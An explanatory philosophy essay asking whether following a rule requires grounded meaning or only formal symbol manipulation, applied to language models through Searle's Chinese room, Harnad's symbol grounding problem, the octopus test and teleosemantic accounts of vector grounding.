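# Does following a rule require grounded meaning, or only formal symbol manipulation?

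## The question and the ideas it needs

Philosophers of language and mind ask what a person or a machine must have, beyond the right behaviour, to count as following a rule. Following a rule might require grasping what its words are about, or only operating correctly on the words as symbols. The question is now also practical, because companies write rules in ordinary English for large language models (the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to apply. From here on, "policy" means a written rule or set of rules that someone tells or trains a language model to apply.

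### One policy, three ways of complying

Suppose a shop's whole policy is the sentence "Refuse refunds requested after 30 days". A customer asks for a refund on a kettle 41 days after buying it, and the shop's automated assistant refuses. At least three different processes could have produced this correct response.

The assistant may have learned to associate talk of refunds with refusal, because its training contained many exchanges in which a customer asks late for a refund and the shop declines. If so, it would give the same answer without the policy sentence.

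The assistant may instead have derived the answer from the symbols. Let R(x) mark x as a refund request, let d(x) be the day of the request, and let F(x) be the instruction to refuse it. The policy is then that, for every x, if R(x) and d(x) > 30, then F(x). For the kettle request k, R(k) holds and d(k) = 41, so F(k) follows. The derivation would work the same way if R stood for library loans, because no step depends on R standing for refund requests.

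Or the assistant may understand the policy. It would then know that a refund returns money to a customer, that days are stretches of time, and that refusing a refund leaves the money where it is. Understanding also fills a gap in the sentence, which leaves out when the 30 days start. Anyone who knows about refunds assumes, without noticing, that they start at the purchase.

The kettle case does not distinguish these, but a different letter might. On day 45, a customer writes to ask about a refund she requested on day 12. An association between late letters, refunds and refusal will probably produce another refusal. The derivation sets d(x) to 12, so the rule does not apply. A clerk who understands the policy reaches the same conclusion, and may also think to apologise for the delay.

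### The same rule, disguised and redefined

An obfuscated rule keeps the structure of a rule but replaces its familiar terms with arbitrary symbols or nonce words, which are invented words with no prior meaning. The refund rule, for example, becomes "Blick rolangs requested after 30 days." A competent reader can still tell that she must blick a rolang requested on day 41, and that the rule doesn't cover one requested on day 12. If her desk has a button labelled "blick", she can apply the rule without error and without knowing what she is doing. But she has to ask what the 30 days are counted from, because the nonce words keep her from using what she knows about refunds. A glossary (a rolang is a return of a customer's payment, to blick is to decline) lets her understand the rule as well as she understood the original.

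The other change keeps the policy sentence and adds a line above it: "In this document, 'refuse' means 'grant'." This is counterfactual semantics, a setting that changes the meaning of a familiar word. The competent reader now grants the request from day 41. She may well suspect a mistake and call the manager, but she knows what the document requires.

The obfuscated rule doesn't contain the word "refuse", so a system's association with that word can't influence its answer. In the redefined rule, the word appears and the association favors the wrong answer, so habit is a poor explanation of a correct one. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the system may have processed the definition properly and then reverted to the usual meaning.

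A rule's surface form is its particular words, their order and their layout. Its stated content is what those words express, including any definitions the rule gives, and paraphrasing the rule doesn't change it. The nonce version with its glossary has the same stated content as the original in a new surface form. In the redefined version, the policy sentence is identical, but the new definitions reverse what it requires.

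### Conforming and following

An agent conforms to a rule when it does what the rule requires for whatever reason, and follows the rule when it does so because of the rule. The assistant that refuses the kettle refund out of habit conforms to the policy without following it.

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, called the two sides of this distinction "fitting" and "guiding". Falling bodies fit the law of falling bodies, but nobody thinks the law guides them. Quine also imagined two schools in Denmark that teach boys English from different grammars, both of which yield exactly the same well-formed sentences. Both grammars fit all the boys, but each guides only half of them, and no list of the sentences the boys accept as good English will show which half is which. Quine concluded that a claim that someone tacitly follows one of two equivalent rules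 must connect with something the person would do differently in observable circumstances. Much of the experimental work on language models is an attempt to find such circumstances.

Quine held that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. "Following" a rule, as used here, requires only that the behavior depend on the rule. Being able to state a rule is also a poor test of whether a language model follows it, because models can state a rule correctly and then break it while carrying out the task, as *Absurd World* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier benchmarks.

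To follow a rule, a model must act because of the rule's content, not merely because it was exposed to the rule's text. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes an experiment in which the instructions presented some rare short sequences, called bigrams, as the building blocks of a new language and asked five models for a story in it. A model might fill its story with bigrams merely because the prompt had just contained them. The rule's text would then be among the causes of the output, but the model would not be following the rule. A control condition therefore exposed the models to unusual material without that instruction. Exposure alone had a detectable effect on every model. In the raw outputs, the instructed stories differed reliably from the effect of mere exposure for four models, but not for Llama.

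### Syntax, semantics and formal manipulation

Syntax concerns the shapes of symbols and how they combine, while semantics concerns what they stand for. Formal symbol manipulation operates on symbols according to only their shape and arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* points out that "formal" describes the manipulation, not the symbols. The symbols may have meaning for somebody, even though the procedure doesn't use it.

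*The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts an example that Alan Turing described in 1948. Turing wrote a chess program for a "paper machine", a set of simple written steps for a person to carry out by hand. The person doesn't need to know how to play chess, or even that the steps are for chess. A string such as "N–QB7" may mean nothing to the person who writes it down, but it is still a chess move.

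A procedure that responds only to the form of symbols can still preserve the relations between their meanings that matter. This idea grew out of nineteenth-century mathematics, when consistent geometries that denied Euclid's parallel postulate shook trust in spatial intuition and mathematicians looked for ways to make every step of a proof explicit. David Hilbert treated proof as a game with symbols, and large parts of mathematics could be handled this way. Turing then showed how a machine could carry out such steps. Similarly, the refund formula gives right answers because somebody chose R, d and F so that their forms correspond to the facts about refunds, and it can't take purchase dates into account until somebody adds them.

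Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use a related contrast from the philosopher Nicholas Shea to separate association from inference. A model that produces "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" makes a content-specific step, one that applies only to those words. Modus ponens, the step from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", works the same way whatever p and q are about. People mix association and inference. They accept an invalid argument more readily when its conclusion is believable, and they find some logic puzzles easier in a familiar setting, such as checking for under-age drinkers. So unless we deny that people follow rules, we should accept that rule-following is compatible with some interference from association.

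### How a language model receives a rule

In older artificial intelligence, programmers wrote the rules into the machine. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of SHRDLU, a program from 1968 that moved virtual blocks in response to typed commands. Its programmer hand-coded the rules for parsing commands, drawing inferences and changing the blocks, and tied the words "red" and "block" to features of the virtual scene.

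A language model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each vector with information from other tokens, so the vector for "it" can come to reflect the noun that "it" refers to. The model uses the updated vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds a likely one to the text, and repeats the process.

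Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it processes text. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and each error adjusts the parameters slightly. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so "refund" should lie close to "reimbursement". "Rolang" has no such neighbours, which is why a change of spelling that looks trivial to us can be a large change for a model. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but, as Millière and Buckner note, cannot reliably follow instructions. Given the refund policy, it might well continue with a clause about exchanges. Developers then train it further on prompts paired with suitable responses (instruction tuning) and on human rankings of its answers. They also train some models, called reasoning models, to write out intermediate steps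 before answering.

When the shop uses such a model, it supplies the policy as text. The operator usually puts it in the system prompt, a block of instructions before the conversation, though it can also go in the user's message. Adding the policy doesn't change the model's parameters. The model processes the policy and the customer's letter as a single sequence of tokens, and whatever authority the policy has over the letter comes from how training shaped the model's response to that kind of text.

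The policy therefore competes with priors, the tendencies a model brings from training before it receives the present instructions. *Absurd World*, which tests models on small, fully specified tasks, found failures that arise specifically when explicit rules contradict these priors. So the association story about the kettle is a serious hypothesis, but the way models are trained does not prove it. Millière and Buckner warn against a "redescription fallacy", the inference that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing more than that. We have to test a trained model to find out what it does with a rule.

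*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, such as a required first word and a ban on exclamation marks, and a program checked every rule. Once there were 80 rules, no model produced a single perfect response, regardless of the rules' layout or position. The experiment measures conforming well, but we can learn much less from it about following, since a model that would never have put an exclamation mark in a short essay gets full credit for that rule.

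### Two questions that are easy to run together

"Does it really understand the rule?" can be a question about whether the system uses the rule's stated content or about whether that content has any connection to the world.

The clerk with the "blick" button shows that the answers can differ. She uses the content of her rule perfectly, even though she couldn't name anything in the world that "blick" connects to. Her colleague has paid out hundreds of refunds and knows what they are, but he turns down the letter of day 45 without reading past the word "refund". The content of the policy has no effect on what he does, even though his words are fully connected to the world.

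Grounding here means referential grounding, a link between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world it is about that doesn't depend on an outside interpreter. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish it from four other things called grounding: ties to perception and movement, ties among words, shared understanding between speakers, and access to a store of facts. They argue that only referential grounding bears on whether a model's words are about anything in their own right.

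The separation has precedents. Marconi (1997), discussed in *Inferential and referential competence*, divided knowledge of word meaning into a competence that relates words to one another and a competence that relates them to the world. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) likewise separates the complaint that models lack symbolic structure from the complaint that they lack grounding, and answers them with different evidence.

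Not everyone will accept that the questions are independent. On one theory that Pavlick describes, a word gets most or all of its meaning from its inferential role, the pattern of inferences into and out of it. If so, a system that handles "refund" correctly in every inference already has most of the meaning, and grounding adds little. Others will object that an ungrounded system has no content to use, only the shapes of symbols. To be neutral between these views, "using the stated content" must have a minimal, testable meaning, namely that behaviour changes when what the rule says changes, but not when only the wording does. A model could pass every test of that kind without settling whether its words are grounded in the world.

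### The main positions

The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program can never by itself amount to understanding. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to the system that uses them, and answered that they need a basis in perception. *Language writ large* argues that language models lack this basis. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a model trained only on text can have referential grounding, provided the right kind of human feedback has shaped it.

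Defenders of the computational view think that correct formal manipulation is enough, or nearly so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* repeats the philosopher John Haugeland's slogan for this view, that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself. The defenders' best-known argument rests on systematicity, which means that certain abilities come together. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Sceptics about language models doubt that the models manage even this, and attribute their successes to memorised patterns that fail when the task looks unfamiliar.

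A view that descends from Ludwig Wittgenstein places rule-following in a shared practice outside the system, where others can correct what one does and ask for reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this view to language models, arguing that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition. Meaning may not be an independent starting point either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) points out that meaning something by a word is much like following a rule, since in both cases some ways of going on are correct and others are not. Anyone who explains rule-following by a prior grasp of meaning may therefore still have to explain what makes some uses of the word "refund" correct and others incorrect.

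## The Chinese room and the replies to it

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't stated in the story, because its programmers had supplied a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts held that the program literally understood the story, and that it explained how people understand stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called these claims "strong AI" and set out to refute them. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

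### The man in the room

Searle asks what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory says minds work. He imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English, which he understands as well as any native speaker. The rules tell him how to match symbols in one batch with symbols in another by shape alone, and which shapes to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story", the third "questions", the symbols he hands back "answers", and the English rules the "program".

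They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. After some practice, his answers in both languages are as good as a native speaker's, and nobody who sees only the answers could tell that he speaks no Chinese.

Searle's 1999 summary omits the English half of the thought experiment, but that half is useful because it compares the same person in two languages. The person knows what the English words mean, but for Chinese has only shapes and rules for handling them. Searle argues that this person has everything a program could provide and still understands nothing of the Chinese story. Schank's computer has nothing that the person lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

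The Chinese room argument is about what is sufficient for understanding. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it understands Chinese by running it. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese, so strong AI is false. He was more careful about the claim that programs explain human understanding, admitting that he hadn't shown it to be false, only that nobody had given a reason to believe it.

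### From syntax to semantics

In 1984 Searle restated the argument in a form that doesn't mention the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays it out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Human minds have mental contents.
3. Syntax by itself is not semantics and is not enough to produce it.
4. So programs by themselves are not minds and are not enough to produce them.

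Few people in this debate deny that minds have contents, so the argument depends mainly on the third premise. Accounts differ on what supports that premise. The encyclopedia treats the Chinese room as the support, but by 1990 Searle was calling the premise a "simple logical truth", which would make the room an illustration the argument doesn't need.

The premise is true of the formal systems that logicians study. A logician lays down symbols and rules for transforming them, and supplies an interpretation separately, if at all, which is why the refund formula could equally be about library loans. *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* (Müller, 2009) makes the same point about hardware. We can read one arrangement of switches as a logical operation or as part of an addition, and neither reading is built into the switches.

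A computer running a program, however, is a physical system whose states cause other states, not just syntax. David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument with one about cakes: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. To escape the parody, Searle must also claim that whatever a machine adds to a program by running it is the wrong sort of thing to produce meaning. He did believe this, because he thought understanding depends on causal powers of the brain, much as lactation depends on particular biochemistry. He pointed out that the same program could run on water pipes, or on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. But his opponents don't grant that such a system would lack understanding, however odd it looks.

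### Whether a machine follows the rulebook

The man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but he does follow rules. He reads an English instruction, understands it, and hands over a particular shape because of it. He manipulates the Chinese symbols formally, but the rules he follows have meaning for him.

A computer running the same program has nobody inside to read the instructions. Ten years after the original paper, Searle argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that this affects whether the computer follows rules. A person doing long division consciously follows its rules, and this explains what she writes down. The machine "is not literally following any rules at all". Its designers made it behave as if it were, which is enough for commercial purposes, and observers ascribe the rules to it.

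Searle's reason is separate from the Chinese room, which was supposed to show that semantics isn't intrinsic to syntax. He now argued that syntax isn't intrinsic to physics. Physics describes voltages, but someone has to decide to treat one voltage as a 0 and another as a 1. Similarly, a natural object shaped like a chair functions as a chair only if somebody uses or regards it as one. He added that, on the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure. If a machine's rules exist only for an interpreter, they can't cause its behaviour.

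Chalmers and Ned Block replied that a wall isn't a computer, because a computer would have gone through the appropriate other states if its input had been different. Searle had expected a reply like this. He accepted that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but thought an observer would still have to assign the computation. Georges Rey objected that a property can be missing from the vocabulary of physics without depending on an observer. This seems right, and it leaves Searle without a sufficient argument for his stronger claim that computation depends on an observer.

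Müller agrees with Searle that the computer doesn't understand, but relies on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely acting according to one. He says that acting according to a rule doesn't require understanding. A computer in a given state takes an input, goes through some steps and produces an output, just as a vending machine takes coins and produces a can. John Haugeland disagreed, arguing that we can make sense of a processor as executing a program only if it responds to the program's instructions as meaningful. In her related "English reply", Margaret Boden pointed out that the man in the room understands the rulebook, and argued that running a program always involves at least that much understanding. *Weak Strong AI* builds on her reply to argue that a computer can, in some cases, understand solely by running a program.

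Müller is more convincing about what happens in the processor. The code for "add" sets switches, and nothing further consults the code and grasps it. But the program still affects what the machine does. Searle noticed that we explain a key's effect by saying that the machine was running the text editor vi rather than emacs. He took such explanations to draw on the programmer's intentions. Yet if you load emacs, the same key does something else, whatever anybody intended. "Following" a rule, in the sense used here, requires this kind of dependence on the program, which is a weaker requirement than Searle's.

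Searle's stricter sense of rule-following also excludes much of what people do. Linguists such as Noam Chomsky explain how we form sentences by appealing to rules that we don't consciously apply. Searle denied that the brain follows such rules, because no outside user interprets it. That puts him close to Quine's strict view of guidance.

### The systems reply

Searle had presented the Chinese room argument at several universities and labelled each reply with the places where he had heard it. The systems reply came from Berkeley. Its defenders agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say that he, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols together form a system that does.

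Searle answers by having the man memorise the rulebook and the symbols and do the calculations in his head, so that he can even work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't know the Chinese for "hamburger". If opponents say that he now contains two subsystems, one for each language, Searle replies that the two are nothing alike. The English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". Searle adds that if a program with the right input and output is enough for understanding, it is hard to see why his stomach doesn't understand things too.

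In a passage quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply*, Block argued that we can't infer that the system doesn't understand Chinese from the fact that the man doesn't, just as we can't infer that Bill's company has never sold uranium to North Korea from the fact that Bill hasn't. If the man memorises the rulebook, the system becomes part of him, but we still can't infer that it doesn't understand Chinese because he doesn't. Jack Copeland observed that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even if we couldn't solve them ourselves.

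David Cole, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on the argument, considers personal questions asked in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't give Searle's height or breakfast, and his beliefs and memories play no part in producing them. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than the man running the program. This is known as the virtual mind reply. The physicist Roger Penrose found it very implausible that carrying out an algorithm could create such a disembodied understanding, particularly if the room were the size of India and its people did the processing.

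Searle's evidence was that the man finds no understanding of Chinese when he introspects. He would find none even if a second mind existed, though Cole's questions don't show that one does. Searle accused his opponents of begging the question by insisting that the system must understand. That is fair against those who insist on it, but not against someone who says only that the system might understand, and this weaker claim is enough to block Searle's conclusion.

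### The robot reply

People at Yale told Searle that the computer needed a body. They argued that it would understand what its symbols mean if it were put inside a robot with a television camera and working limbs, so that it could perceive, walk and hammer nails.

Searle first notes that the robot reply gives up the idea that thinking is only formal symbol manipulation, because it adds causal relations with the world. Then he imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands back move its legs, but as far as he can tell, he has only been given more symbols to match.

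Jerry Fodor, commenting on Searle's paper in 1980, agreed that running the brain's program wouldn't be enough to have beliefs. But he thought Searle had shown only that a man sitting in the robot's head is the wrong causal connection between symbols and world. Fodor thought another connection might work, though he admitted that nobody knew what the right ones were. Boden thought Searle was also wrong to look for understanding in the man, because the man plays the part of the robot's brain, and people understand English but their brains don't.

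Fodor's reply has merit, but it doesn't save strong AI as Searle defined it. Tim Crane thinks that meaning might arise once the outside world affects the room, but he concedes that thinking then can't be symbol manipulation alone. The symbol grounding problem is the question of what the connections between symbols and the world would have to be like, and it has its own literature.

### The brain simulator reply

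Researchers at Berkeley and M.I.T. proposed a program that copies the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain, synapse by synapse, as she understands a story. They argued that anyone who denies that the program understands the story must also deny that she does.

Searle thought the brain simulator reply was odd coming from believers in strong AI, since the attraction of their view was that we could learn how the mind works without learning how the brain works. He then replaced the man's symbols with water pipes. The man looks up which valves to open, each connection corresponds to a synapse, and the Chinese answers come out of the pipes. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies only the pattern of neuron firings, not the brain's power to produce mental states.

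The encyclopedia notes that the argument now has a different basis. In the original room, Searle could appeal to what he would or wouldn't understand. Here the man only works the valves, and we have to rely on an intuition that plumbing can't understand anything. Paul and Patricia Churchland tried to undermine such intuitions with a "luminous room", in which someone waves a magnet in the dark, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. Steven Pinker explains that the waves are too slow for us to see them as light, and that Searle has likewise slowed computation down until we no longer recognise it as understanding. But physicists can use an independent theory of light to predict what the magnet should do. Nobody has a comparable theory of understanding, so the analogy gives us a reason to distrust the intuition, but not a reason to believe that plumbing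 can understand.

Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells, one by one, with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. You would go on talking as before. As Pylyshyn presents Searle's view, you would eventually stop meaning anything by what you said, and it is hard to say when this would happen or whether you would notice.

Searle also considered a combination of the three replies, a robot with a simulated brain whose behaviour we couldn't distinguish from a human's. He agreed that we would find it irresistible to credit the robot with a mind, but only until we found out that a formal program was producing the behaviour.

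### The other minds reply

The last of the main replies, also from Yale, is that we know other people understand Chinese only from how they behave, so if a computer behaves the same way, we should say it understands Chinese too.

Searle answers the other minds reply by saying that his question is what we attribute to others when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. He argues that it can't be just a program and its output, because the room has both without understanding.

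This relies on the room having already succeeded. It also leaves Searle with a problem. If extraterrestrials arrived and talked to us sensibly, would we have to scan their brains before deciding that they understood us? Cole raises a related problem: natural selection acts on behaviour, so if a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, understanding would bring no advantage, and it is unclear why it evolved. Searle could answer that the biology that produces animals' behaviour also happens to produce understanding. But then no test of behaviour alone could tell us whether a machine understands in his sense.

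### From understanding to rule-following

Searle has a good case that a person can carry out a program without understanding what its symbols mean, as Turing's paper chess machine already suggested. But he has not ruled out that something else in the room understands, and the third premise doesn't rule it out unless he also shows that a running machine has nothing relevant beyond syntax. Philosophers still disagree sharply about the argument as a whole. Julian Baggini called it perhaps the most famous counterexample in history, while Daniel Dennett considered it "clearly a fallacious and misleading argument".

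Even if Searle is right about understanding, we need another step to reach a conclusion about rules. Suppose the papers passed into the room include the shop's refund policy in Chinese, followed by a letter from the customer with the kettle. The man follows his rulebook and hands out a refusal, but he doesn't know that there is a refund policy. Now someone outside replaces the policy with one that allows refunds within 60 days, and the man, still following the same rulebook, hands out an approval. If they reword the policy without changing what it requires, his answer stays the same.

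So the room's behaviour depends on what the policy says, although nobody in the room knows what a refund is. In the minimal sense, the room uses the policy's stated content. Searle could fairly object that the man responds only to shapes, but that objection is about grounding, and the room's behaviour still depends on what the policy says.

We need another premise to conclude that the room doesn't follow the policy, namely that following a rule requires understanding it. Müller adds this premise, and he takes understanding a rule to mean giving it an interpretation. Wittgenstein saw a difficulty with this, because the interpretation would seem to need interpreting too.

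### The argument applied to language models

In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room as science fiction, because no program came close to holding the conversation that Searle described. Language models have removed that objection and changed what the rulebook would contain. Schank's team wrote their restaurant script by hand, but nobody writes a language model's parameters. If the man in the room ran such a model, he would follow English instructions for multiplying and adding long lists of numbers, with no mention of restaurants or refunds. The refund policy would arrive in Chinese with the customer's letter. This weakens Searle's suggestion that explanations by program depend on a programmer's intentions, since no programmer intended the particular steps that lead from the policy to the refusal.

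*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) presents two newer thought experiments, both without a rulebook, alongside Searle's. In the Octopus Test, an octopus listens in on messages between two people and learns to imitate them. In the National Library of Thailand, a reader tries to learn Thai from Thai books alone. Both are closer than Searle's room to the way a language model learns, and both raise the question of whether anyone could learn meaning from text without some other access to the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still "deeply divided" over whether language models understand what they read and write.

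Asking the models whether they understand doesn't help. The encyclopedia reports that in 2024 ChatGPT said it understood English words, but when asked about Searle, it agreed that his argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. People have often written both things about computers, so a model trained on their writing could produce either answer without any insight into itself.

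The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has suggested that chatbots understand some of what they say in the way that people understand quantum mechanics, using the equations to make predictions without deeply understanding why they are as they are. Searle allowed that understanding comes in degrees, and said he understood French less well than English, and German less well still. But he put the computer's understanding at zero, so he would have to say that people who use the equations have something the chatbot entirely lacks, presumably knowledge of what the equations are about.

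## What it would take for symbols to be about the world

The robot reply to Searle left open which connections between symbols and the world could give the symbols meaning. Stevan Harnad took up this question in 1990 and called it the symbol grounding problem. He considered symbol systems, in which rules combine and transform arbitrarily shaped symbols by shape alone, and people can interpret the results as being about something. The refund formula is a small example. Harnad asked how the symbols could be about things in the world without an outside interpreter.

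Suppose the shop adds "Do not help customers make weapons" to its policy, and a customer writes to ask how to fix a bread knife to the end of a broom handle. To apply the rule, the assistant has to work out that a knife on a pole is a weapon, although the letter doesn't use the word. If the shop later gives the assistant a camera, the assistant may also have to recognise such a weapon on the counter. People in the debate about grounding disagree about which of these tasks depends on it.

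### The Chinese dictionary

Harnad imagined a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary to learn Chinese from. As Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it, the learner can look up a string of symbols, then look up the symbols that define it, but never gets off the "merry-go-round" to anything the symbols stand for. Longer definitions wouldn't help. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a blog exchange in which Harnad writes as "SH", he says the trouble with dictionary definitions is that they are circular, not that they are only approximate.

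In an English dictionary, the learner might find "weapon" defined as an instrument for causing injury, "injury" as bodily harm, and "harm" as injury. She could use these definitions to answer many questions about weapons, and might even work out that a spear is one, but she couldn't pick out a spear from a table of kitchen tools.

Harnad's solution was to tie some symbols to the senses. An iconic representation is a transformed copy of the pattern that an object projects onto a sensory surface, such as the image of a knife on the eye. A categorical representation keeps only the features that stay the same across a category, so that the system can tell knives from spoons at any angle. Harnad expected neural networks to provide both kinds well, and suggested combining the networks with a symbolic system that would handle the remaining tasks.

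This works better for "knife" than for "weapon". A spear, a brick and a bottle of acid look nothing alike, so hardly anyone could learn the word from sensory features alone. Harnad's later work deals with such words by distinguishing direct from indirect grounding.

### Direct and indirect grounding

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad describes direct grounding as the result of trial and error. A child handles things, finds out whether she responded correctly to each kind, and gradually learns to detect the features that matter. She can then ground other words indirectly, through definitions that use words she has already grounded. Harnad and his colleagues analysed dictionaries and found that around 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the others. For example, someone who has grounded "hurt", "person" and "use" can learn "weapon"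 from a sentence, so it needn't be among the 1,000.

Harnad argues that a language model trained on text can't ground words directly or indirectly. It has no body with which to learn categories directly, and indirect grounding has to start from directly grounded words. Adding photographs of knives wouldn't be enough, because he thinks grounding requires the ability to act on things as well as sense them.

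An anonymous correspondent suggested to Harnad that models are grounded indirectly through other people's experience, just as blind people learn a great deal about colour from sighted people. Harnad replied that blind people can learn from such descriptions because they have grounded enough words in direct experience. A model has no experience of its own to connect the descriptions to.

If Harnad is right, the assistant should have trouble with the object on the counter, since he says it can't recognise or handle things. It could still deal with the letter about the broom handle, because Harnad thinks a model can simulate understanding by recombining what grounded people have written, and people have written plenty about spears. He even allows that a model can teach someone the meaning of a word, because the words in a definition have to be grounded only for the learner. So the assistant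 could refuse the customer's request and explain the rule to a new clerk, even though "weapon" would mean something only to the people involved.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued for much the same position in 2020, but about models trained on text. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer both castaways itself. It has never encountered a coconut and knows only which signals tend to come before and after the signal for "coconut". Bender and Koller concluded that the octopus hasn't learned what the word means, because it can't connect the word with anything outside the messages.

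They also thought the castaways would notice, because the octopus would fail to give a suitable answer if one of them asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and they retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch.

In the original version, the octopus gives worse answers because it lacks grounding. A similar system applying the weapons rule might miss that a catapult is a weapon if the customer described it only as a bent branch and a length of rope. In the retold version, the octopus gives good answers and lacks only meaning, so a similar system would apply the rule to the customer's letter as well as a person would. The performance of language models is evidence against the original prediction, but it doesn't show whether the octopus means anything by "coconut".

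### From symbols to vectors

Unlike Harnad's symbols, the vectors in a language model aren't arbitrary, because training shapes them according to how people use words. But a vector's position relates it only to other vectors, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think Harnad's problem returns for language models. They call this the vector grounding problem. Harnad doesn't think the change from symbols to vectors makes any difference, because vector algebra is itself the manipulation of symbols with arbitrary shapes.

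Coelho Mollo and Millière object that the other four kinds of grounding only connect one representation with another. Sensorimotor grounding would connect the word "weapon" with stored images of blades and the feel of gripping a handle, and relational grounding with words such as "knife" and "injury". A clerk and a customer achieve communicative grounding when they work out that they mean the same thing by "weapon", and an assistant that consults a database of prohibited items has epistemic grounding. In each case we can ask what makes the image, the other word or the database entry about anything. Only referential grounding connects the word with actual weapons.

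They allow a partial exception for logical words. The meaning of "and" may consist entirely in the inferences it permits, so a model that has learned those inferences may have learned its whole meaning. This matters for rules because much of their structure comes from words like "not", "if" and "unless". An ungrounded assistant could fully grasp that the shop's policy forbids something, and that the ban holds unless the policy states an exception. The grounding problem would affect only words such as "weapon" and "customer".

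Their case against sensorimotor grounding works against a proposal to connect words with inner pictures, but it is less convincing as a reply to Harnad. He says that by grounding he means the capacity to recognise and manipulate the things words refer to, which is more than a link between two representations.

### How an internal state can be about something

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their account of referential grounding on teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a representation is about by its function. These theories start from the idea that every effect carries information about its cause. Smoke carries information about fire, and certain cells in the visual cortex carry information about edges because edges in front of the eyes activate them. But most effects don't represent anything, so the theories add that the system must use the information, for example to find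 food.

A representation must also be able to be wrong. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, people see the edges of a triangle where there are none, and their edge-detecting cells may fire anyway. To call this a mistake, we need a standard for what the cells are supposed to do. According to teleosemantics, the standard comes from their evolutionary history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, which is why hearts still exist. Similarly, the cells have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it. When they fire without an edge, they fail to perform that function and so misrepresent the scene.

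In the 2026 version of their article, Coelho Mollo and Millière turn this into two conditions. An internal state is referentially grounded if it stands in a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and if a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. Learning can count as selection, so a child who learns about knives in Harnad's way, by handling them and sometimes making mistakes, should acquire states that meet both conditions. The disagreement is about whether training on text can also produce such states.

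Coelho Mollo and Millière think the causal condition is fairly easy to meet. People write about things they have seen and done, so their text carries information about the world, and training passes some of it on to the model. This link to the world is indirect, but people also rely on many indirect links. Most have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because they learned of it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that models depend on people for all such links, which is a substantial difference from animals.

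The selection condition is harder to meet. Success in pretraining depends only on predicting the text that comes next. But when developers later train the model on human rankings, and the judges rank the more truthful answer higher, success depends on how things are in the world. This training preserves internal states because they carry information that helps the model give true answers, so carrying that information becomes their function.

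Coelho Mollo and Millière say that training for harmlessness also involves the world, because whether an answer is harmful depends on what it could lead to. This part of their account bears most directly on the weapons rule. If judges reject answers that could help someone get hurt, training should favour internal states that distinguish dangerous devices from safe ones. The model's use of "weapon" could then be grounded even if it has had no sensory or physical contact with weapons.

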